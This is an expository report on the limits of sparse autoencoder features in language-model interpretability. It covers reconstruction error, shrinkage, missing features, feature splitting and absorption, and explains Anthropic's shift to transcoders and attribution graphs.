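# The Limits of Sparse Autoencoder Features and Anthropic's Turn to Transcoders and Attribution Graphs

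## Feature dictionaries and the task of explaining a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the calculations inside a neural network to try to explain how it turns its input into its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and has funded this kind of research since its founding.

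Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders and attribution graphs as its main tools. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break the activity at one place in a model into a long list, or dictionary, of units that a person can often name. Transcoders imitate part of the model's calculation, and attribution graphs trace how the units affect one another as the model produces a particular output. Understanding why a good dictionary was not enough requires a rough picture of how a language model works.

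### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model first converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. It holds hundreds of numbers per position in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

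Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position, and applies a fixed linear map to what it takes. Researchers can study the pattern and the map separately, which matters later in this report.

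The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The units between the two matrices are its neurons, and there are typically four for every number in the residual vector. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

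The residual stream only adds up the layers' outputs, with no nonlinear step of its own. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can therefore multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one to find how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. They called these products virtual weights.

An MLP layer can't be explained with such a product, because the effect of one input depends on the others. A small change in one input has no effect on a ReLU neuron's output when the neuron's total input is well below zero, but it does when other inputs have already raised that total above zero. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the models they studied in 2021 because they had had much less success with them, and they called the omission a major weakness.

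### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to study an MLP layer is to find what activates each neuron. This sometimes works in image classifiers. The vision model Inception v1 has neurons that respond to curves and little else, but it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The method works less well in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

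One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature here is a unit of meaning with its own direction in the space of activations, that is, its own mix of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these extra directions are not exactly at right angles, features interfere: when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the remaining noise.

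Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial features x, had the network squeeze them into fewer dimensions, and trained it to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the network had two dimensions for five features, and the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the network began to store more than two, which caused some interference between them. In somewhat larger versions, the extra features first appeared in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and shared one dimension. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features at any level of sparsity. The data were synthetic, and the researchers wrote that it was very unclear how far the results generalise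 to real networks.

Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to avoid the problem by training a language model without superposition. They gave up because ordinary language-model training rewards polysemantic neurons even when researchers force activity to be as sparse as possible. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

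### The sparse autoencoder

That left the option of separating a model's features after it was trained. Mathematicians had long studied the general problem under the name dictionary learning. Given many dense vectors, the task is to find a large set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this approximately with a two-layer network.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. Let x be the model's activations at one chosen place for one token. The encoder computes how active each feature i is:

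fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The encoder vector eᵢ is the direction the feature reads from, and the bias bᵢ sets a threshold that the reading must pass. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction the feature writes to. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

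The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. It grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with few of them. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the decoder vector. Without it, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

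Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access from its activations. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as capable as one at extracting features.

They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several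 languages and to pictures of it, though the SAE's training data contained only text.

The loss has no term for interpretability. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for their actual goal, and admit that they had no principled way to know whether they had balanced accuracy and sparsity correctly. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model does next. An SAE is trained to reproduce its input vector, so it can score very well on this loss and still give no information about how the model computed that vector or uses it afterward.

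### Naming a state and explaining a step

Naming what a model represents at a given point is a different task from explaining how it gets from there to an output. Bricken and colleagues made this distinction clear from the start and called decomposition "just the beginning" of the work. Anthropic made the same point to a general audience in its May 2024 announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which says that the researchers have the features but "still need to find the circuits they are involved in."

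Chris Olah and co-workers originally defined a circuit as a piece of a neural network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Later writers used the term for almost any set of components, with the strength of each link estimated by some experiment or attribution method. Here, a circuit means a set of features joined by links that a person can interpret, which is close to the original sense.

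In arithmetic, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found features that push a model toward answering with a number ending in 5, and these receive input from features that respond to sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. A dictionary alone would list all these features as active, but it would not show the links between them, which are needed to explain how the model adds.

Experiments on single features partly explain a computation. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences the output and does not merely accompany mentions of the bridge. The experiment does not show the steps between the feature and the answer, or what normally activates the feature.

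By the spring of 2024, several groups were building circuits out of SAE features, but MLP layers made these circuits hard to explain. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function and is involved in many features at once, so no single weight connects the two features. Researchers can switch the earlier feature off and measure the change in the later one, or estimate that change with gradients. Both methods give the size of the effect on a particular input, but they don't show how the neurons produced it.

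### From October 2023 to March 2025

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper that made SAEs famous, followed on 21 May 2024. It settled the main doubt about the earlier paper by showing that SAEs could work on a model of commercial size. In it, the team also first discussed its reservations at length and expressed a wish to move toward explaining computation. Templeton and colleagues had placed their SAEs on the residual stream rather than the MLP layers, partly to save compute and partly to avoid a problem they expected the MLP layers to cause. They wrote that they "would ideally like" to train transcoders for the MLP layers, and explained why they could not yet see how.

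In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published the first detailed treatment of the idea, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They noted that other researchers had proposed it earlier, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it far.

The clearest record of what the Anthropic team thought stood in its way is a short note by Olah called "The Next Five Hurdles". It appeared in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal reports that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, then the difficulty of scaling up from parts to whole models, with superposition in attention a distant third. Work on SAEs had since made real progress on the basic form of superposition. He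 saw five obstacles left:

1. Missing features. A dictionary may contain only a small part of what the model represents. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that theirs was short by orders of magnitude, and in the same July update Olah compared the rarest features to dark matter.

2. Cross-layer superposition. A model can spread a single feature over the MLP layers of several neighbouring layers, in which case a dictionary fitted to any one of those layers catches only a fragment of it.

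3. Attention superposition. What holds for neurons may hold for attention heads as well. If a model spreads one kind of attention over many heads, a researcher who studies the heads one by one will misread them.

4. Interference weights. Features that share neurons end up with nonzero weights between them even where the connection does no useful work. Anyone who reads a circuit off the weights has to separate these accidental links from the real ones.

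5. Zooming out. A researcher who had every feature and every link would hold millions of small facts, and would still have to turn them into an understanding of the model as a whole.

Templeton and colleagues had already included all five obstacles, though less neatly organized, in the limitations they listed in May. Olah's note made them the main agenda. Most of them concern the step from features to circuits. Missing features are a problem with the dictionary itself, but attention superposition, interference weights and the work of zooming out would remain even if the dictionary were complete. Olah did not conclude that SAEs had failed. He was fairly optimistic because researchers could work on these problems in parallel, whereas the basic form of superposition had delayed nearly all downstream work.

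*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 25 October 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads from and writes to several layers at once. Two of the reasons given for it bear on circuits. The first was cross-layer superposition. The second was that many features persist in the residual stream from layer to layer, so separate SAEs at each layer find the same feature repeatedly, which clutters causal diagrams. The note also reported early experiments with cross-layer transcoders, which read from the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It suggested that such parts might be combined into a "replacement model" that researchers could study in place of the original. The circuit work was still a plan at that stage, and the researchers promised results later.

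Anthropic published the results on 27 March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they moved away from SAEs because SAEs are suboptimal for circuit analysis, since they "decompose representations rather than computations." A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features therefore stand in for what the layer does, and researchers can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another without working through the neurons between them. The criticism applies only to circuit analysis, and transcoders belong to the same family of methods as SAEs. They still use a sparse dictionary of features, with encoder and decoder vectors and a sparsity penalty much as before, but the dictionary has to predict something different. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work,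 likewise presented it as an extension of the earlier feature research.

The stated reason for switching to transcoders is that the links between SAE features were missing. Two other complaints about SAEs were current by then, but they are not part of that stated reason. One is reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features fail to rebuild. The other is feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace one general feature as a dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues discuss both as limitations of their own new method, so they can hardly have thought that transcoders had fixed either.

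Writers outside Anthropic have since given their own reasons for preferring transcoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, gives a reason close to Anthropic's, that SAEs are partly "blind" to how MLP layers work, while transcoders show how a layer transforms the information passing through it. *DifFRACT* (2026) adds a practical argument that Ameisen and colleagues did not use to justify the move. Its experiments compare the two methods inside FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, at three depths and separately for image and text data. Each SAE and its matching transcoder had the same architecture and training and had to reproduce the same MLP output. They differed only in that the SAE received that output as its input, while the transcoder received the MLP layer's input. In all six comparisons, the transcoders balanced sparsity against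 error about as well as the SAEs or modestly better. This suggests that switching to transcoders sacrifices little on this measure, at least for image generators, but the result dates from June 2026 and could not have influenced the team's decision in March 2025.

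## Measuring what a feature dictionary misses

The activations that an SAE rebuilds from its features never match the model's real activations exactly. Researchers measure the mismatch mainly by comparing the two sets of activations directly, or by running the model on the rebuilt activations and measuring how much worse it predicts text.

### Comparing the vectors

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the squared length of the activation, ‖x‖². Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE rebuilds it as (3, 3). The error is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1, while the activation has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25. The normalized error is 1/25, so the SAE leaves 4% unexplained.

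Published figures usually subtract the average activation x̄ first, since one fixed vector could reproduce the average without any features. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), with both averages taken over many tokens:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Many papers report 1 − FVU as "variance explained." Subtracting the average can change the result a lot. If the average activation in the example were (3, 2), the denominator would be 4 instead of 25, and the same rebuilt vector would leave 25% unexplained.

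The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reported 1–15% unexplained for SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. These figures can't be used to judge which team trained better SAEs, because the SAEs were trained on different models, at different places within them, and with different numbers of active features.

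The percentage can also make a dictionary look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models with a few extremely large activation values, which occur at a few token positions. These values can put almost all of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction nearly perfectly, and errors in every other direction barely affect the percentage. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the error outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. The effect is much smaller in some other dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, a publicly released set of SAEs, where the error outside the dominant direction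 was about 2.1 times the reported error.

### Running the model on the rebuilt vector

For the stricter test, a researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The increase in loss shows how much the model's predictions depended on what the SAE left out.

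This test can disagree with the first because the later layers don't use every direction equally. Suppose the SAE had rebuilt (3, 4) as (4, 4) instead of (3, 3). Its normalized error would still be 4%. But if the later layers used only the second number, the error in (4, 4) would have no effect on the output, while the error in (3, 3) would reduce the number they use by a quarter. In general, a small error δ changes the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An SAE with few active features lowers its squared error most by covering the directions in which activations vary most, but the model may be more sensitive to other directions.

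Reconstruction error and the increase in loss agree well in some settings. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. When they changed only the dictionary size and kept the number of active features fixed, the increase in loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. Reconstruction error was a less reliable guide to loss across different kinds of SAE, since some kinds gave a lower loss than others at the same reconstruction error.

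Variance explained can be even more misleading when comparing models. The February 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes SAEs with only eight active features per token in the middle layers of two Pythia models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the SAE explained 81% of the variance, and the model's loss rose by 66% when it ran on the rebuilt activations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the SAE explained 96%, but the loss rose by about 77%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so its SAE could explain a larger share and still make larger absolute errors.

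The result shows that an SAE can explain 96% of the variance and still badly damage the model's predictions. The log does not establish that larger models are harder to rebuild, because the uncertainty ranges for the two loss figures overlap and each SAE had seen only 10 million tokens of training data. In a separate comparison with 32 active features, training on ten times as much data reversed the order of the two models and cut both loss increases to 10% or less.

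The loss itself is easy to present flatteringly. Many papers report "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with replacing the activation by zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE gets a high score by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. An SAE that raises it to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the loss, even though the model now typically gives the correct token about 16% less probability.

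Gao and colleagues obtained exactly this score, 98.2%, for their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and read from GPT-4's residual stream. They preferred to measure the damage by the computing power needed to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. That was 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. By this measure the SAE had lost a great deal, even though its dictionary was one of the largest of its time.

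### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

If an SAE missed only unimportant detail, its errors should do no more damage than random noise of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on GPT-2 small. He replaced a residual-stream activation either with the SAE's version or with a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence. The divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the SAE's version as for the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

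Gurnee concluded that the errors were systematic, and that reducing their size might not make the reconstructions more faithful. But his random points were equally likely to lie in any direction from the original activation, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The random points therefore differed from the original mostly in directions that the model seldom uses.

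In October 2024, Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They drew pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. They confirmed Gurnee's result for uniform noise, but SAE errors generally had an effect similar to that of the new baseline, and nearly the same effect at layer 6. Results varied considerably between layers.

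SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other changes of the same size in directions the model uses. This makes Gurnee's finding much less puzzling, but it also means the part SAEs miss is not harmless noise.

### Shrinkage

Some reconstruction error comes from features that the dictionary contains but measures too weakly. This problem, called shrinkage, follows from the sparsity penalty in the standard SAE. Take one feature with a decoder vector of length 1, and suppose that it is present in the activation with strength a. If the SAE estimates its strength as f, the loss is

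(a − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 4 and λ = 1, the best value for training is 3.5, although the true strength is 4. The penalty is meant to turn unnecessary features off, but it also lowers the ones that should be on. Templeton and colleagues listed shrinkage among the limitations of their SAEs in May 2024. They believed that it significantly harmed performance however many features the dictionary had learned.

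By then several groups had found ways to reduce this shrinkage. Gated SAEs calculate which features are active separately from how strong they are, so the sparsity penalty no longer pulls the strengths down. JumpReLU SAEs set every value below a threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues used, drop the penalty and keep the k most active features for each token.

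Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing a trained dictionary and its choice of active features, then searching for the strengths that gave the lowest error. The best strengths were higher on average than the original ones for standard SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two kinds, so TopK must also have chosen better features or combinations of features.

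Anthropic repeated the comparison in June 2024 and found that Gated and TopK SAEs both had much lower error than standard ones at the same sparsity. Its researchers also scored 100 features for interpretability without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no clear difference. The new SAEs had more features active on a large share of tokens. At 100 active features per token, a TopK SAE had dozens of features active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these were hard to interpret. The team warned that a method could fix shrinkage and greatly reduce error without finding better features.

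Delisle and Tan found that dropping the penalty also makes features less consistent between training runs in models with massive activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each run learns a different one. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had a close match in another run. Adding a penalty on feature strength back to the TopK loss raised the figure to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by no more than 1% each.

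How much shrinkage remains in newer dictionaries is less clear. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that vectors rebuilt by the Gemma Scope SAEs were about 10% shorter than the originals. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports almost no shrinkage in the same family of SAEs. Both can be right, because a missing feature can also shorten the rebuilt vector. An SAE with no feature for the second number would rebuild (3, 4) as (3, 0), which has length 3 instead of 5, even though the SAE measured the first number correctly.

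### Features too rare to learn

Interpretability researchers use "dark matter" in two senses. Olah used it for the rare features that no SAE has learned. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, he estimated their number by starting from an SAE that had found 13 million features, some of which represented San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where particular streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the model has a feature for each, it must have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion.

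The argument is a rough estimate and depends on the model having a separate feature for each place. Templeton and colleagues had more direct evidence that features were missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also found that common chemical elements, cities, animals and foods usually had a feature, while rare ones often did not. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features (those that still activated at all). By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

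Making a dictionary that large takes a lot of compute, partly because many features die during training. In the 34-million-feature SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained inactive features to predict the remaining error.

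Even without dead features, the computing power needed to train an SAE grows faster than the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues suggested that the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of features, if an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it. The computing power needed for each training step also grows with the number of features, so a dictionary a hundred times larger would take 10,000 times as much computing power in total. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed to train SAEs on GPT-4 grew more slowly, which would lower the factor to about 2,000, though they expected this trend to break down eventually. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

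*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) also warns that a larger dictionary may not use its new features for rare concepts. Some features may need more than one dimension, such as a circle representing the days of the week. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, SAEs slightly lowered their loss by covering the circle with more and more features, each active on a smaller arc. If this happens in language models, an SAE could use much of its extra capacity on a few common concepts it already covers.

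A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still capture the information through other features. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, so the SAE might rebuild the activation well without a New York City feature. Olah noted that the rarest features probably matter less because the model seldom uses them. In his view, whether researchers can ever find them depends on making dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

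### Variance that the features leave unexplained

In the other sense, dark matter is the unexplained part of the activations. A rare feature is absent from almost every token, so leaving it out of the dictionary adds almost nothing to the average error. A dictionary could therefore lack most of a model's features and still explain nearly all of the variance.

Engels and colleagues studied this second kind in October 2024, using publicly released SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages and computed the error x − x̂ for each. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations to predict the error from the original activation x, and tested them on the rest.

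The errors were surprisingly predictable. The regressions explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of the error, and more than 90% in many cases. They also explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE, and often about half. If the SAEs had already extracted all the simple structure, a linear map should have found little left to predict. Shrinkage alone cannot explain this result, because it would make the predicted error point in almost the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

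Larger SAEs had lower error than smaller ones, but they mostly did badly on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a single constant.

Engels and colleagues divided each SAE error into a linear part, which a linear regression predicts from the activation, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, SAEs with larger dictionaries but the same number of active features had less linear error and about the same nonlinear error. The researchers inferred that features the SAE has not yet learned lie mainly in the linear part, which is where the two meanings of dark matter overlap. The nonlinear part might remain no matter how large the dictionary is.

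One test of whether linear and nonlinear error differ was to train a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, and both new SAEs were trained on the errors of a single original SAE. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as the dictionary grew, so the pattern does not hold throughout the models.

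Linear and nonlinear error each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. A slower but more accurate way of choosing active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

Gao and colleagues had already found signs of such a limit in June 2024. Their formula for how error falls as a dictionary grows fitted the data much better when it included some error that remains at any dictionary size. For GPT-4 with 128 active features per token, their published coefficients give an error of about 23% for a dictionary of 16 million features, and about 18 percentage points of that would remain even with an infinitely large dictionary. The limit is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues did not know its cause, but suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse features cannot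 capture. Allowing more active features lowers the limit but makes each token's explanation longer.

Later work suggests that an SAE's training text also affects its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* compared the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained on text from a single domain. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity tested, and the model's predictions degraded less when their output replaced its activations. An SAE that covers every subject has less capacity for each one, which accounts for some of its unexplained variance. Specialising helps when a researcher knows the subject in advance, but it doesn't help with a model's behaviour on arbitrary text.

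### How a missing feature breaks a circuit

A gap in the dictionary can remove the link between a cause and its effect in a traced computation. Suppose a model is given "The secretaries near the cars" and must choose between "has" and "have". An early feature responds to the plural noun "secretaries", a middle layer represents that the subject is plural, and a late feature then promotes "have". If the dictionary has no feature for the middle step, the activation rebuilt from it may lose that information. If so, the late feature stays off, and the model may choose the wrong verb even though the dictionary correctly describes the first and last steps.

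Marks and colleagues faced this problem when they built circuits from SAE features in March 2024. They wrote each activation as the sum of its active features and an error term, so that the sum exactly equals the real activation. They kept the error terms in the circuit, as Anthropic's attribution graphs later did. But each error term is a single vector that combines everything the dictionary missed at that point. It can show that something outside the dictionary affected the late feature, but not what it was.

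They measured the damage with sentences like the one about the secretaries. For each circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and checked how much of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. However, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely reduced performance, and even large circuits could not restore it. Removing the error terms from the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) repeated the experiment using a different measure of each node's influence and found the same pattern.

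The position of the SAE probably explains the difference. Deleting the error terms for an MLP or attention output affects only what one layer adds, whereas deleting the error terms for the residual stream removes all the information the dictionary missed up to that point. The SAEs in this experiment left only 1–15% of the variance unexplained, yet the model depended heavily on that unexplained part.

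Engels and colleagues tried to predict the errors of one residual-stream SAE from the features that SAEs had found in the layer's inputs. These features explained at most about 10% of the error.

Average error is also weak evidence of whether the circuit for a particular prompt will be complete. A feature for one San Francisco coffee shop would be active on so few tokens that its absence would hardly change the unexplained variance. But without that feature, the circuit for a question about the shop could lack the step that connects the name to the answer.

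## Judging whether features are at a useful level of detail

A dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly could still be awkward to use if its features are much narrower than the concepts a researcher wants to follow through a computation. How narrow the features are depends partly on how many the dictionary has.

### From one feature to many

Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This feature seemed to be active on every token of such strings. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, three features together covered the same strings, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more base64 features.

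Two of the three features were easy to explain, since one preferred letters and the other digits. The third made sense only when the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The digit feature also had a distinct effect on the output. It gave much less support to another digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would normally have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The narrower features had therefore captured distinctions that the model uses in its predictions.

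Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller one summarises this set by merging similar features. On this view, dictionary size sets the level of detail, and the exact size matters less than it might seem. But they also saw some features split and others merge from one size to the next, so the features didn't form a neat tree.

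Splitting can spread one step of a computation over several features. If the model has a single internal signal for "this is base64", a circuit built from the small dictionary could show it as one node, while a circuit built from the larger dictionary would show up to three, each active on different tokens. Someone who followed only the feature for letters might conclude that the mechanism doesn't apply to digits.

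### Why the sparsity penalty favours narrow features

A narrow feature can also lower the loss without capturing any new distinction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active.

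Suppose that "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the activation for a blue square is (1, 1). Two general features rebuild it with a strength of 1 each. A single "blue square" feature, whose decoder vector also has length 1 but points halfway between the two, rebuilds it with a strength of √2. The sparsity penalties are:

two general features: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

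one narrow feature: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the narrow feature gives the lower loss for any positive λ, even if the model handles colour and shape entirely separately. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their training also favours the narrow feature, because it takes up one of the k available places instead of two.

The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations can have their own features. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need only 200 general features, but 10,000 narrow ones if each colour-shape pair gets its own. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations, so adding features doesn't simply fill in what was missing.

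### Gaps in general features

Sometimes the general feature remains but stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". The SAE can activate fewer features by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for the word 'short'".

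They proved that this lowers the loss in a simple case. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

encoder vectors: e₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and e₂ = f₂

decoder vectors: d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general feature has strength 1 − δ and the specific one has strength 1, so the SAE rebuilds (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. The strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as absorption increases. Chanin and colleagues used a penalty that ignores the lengths of the decoder vectors, and it falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The penalty in the standard loss given earlier includes those lengths and falls from 2 to 1.41.

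The proof compares only solutions of this form, but trained SAEs reached the same one. In a toy experiment with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. In that case, the general feature's strength fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

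Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by prompting Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the letter from the residual stream, and compared it with the features of the public Gemma Scope SAEs. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where a score of 1 would mean it was active on every S word and no others.

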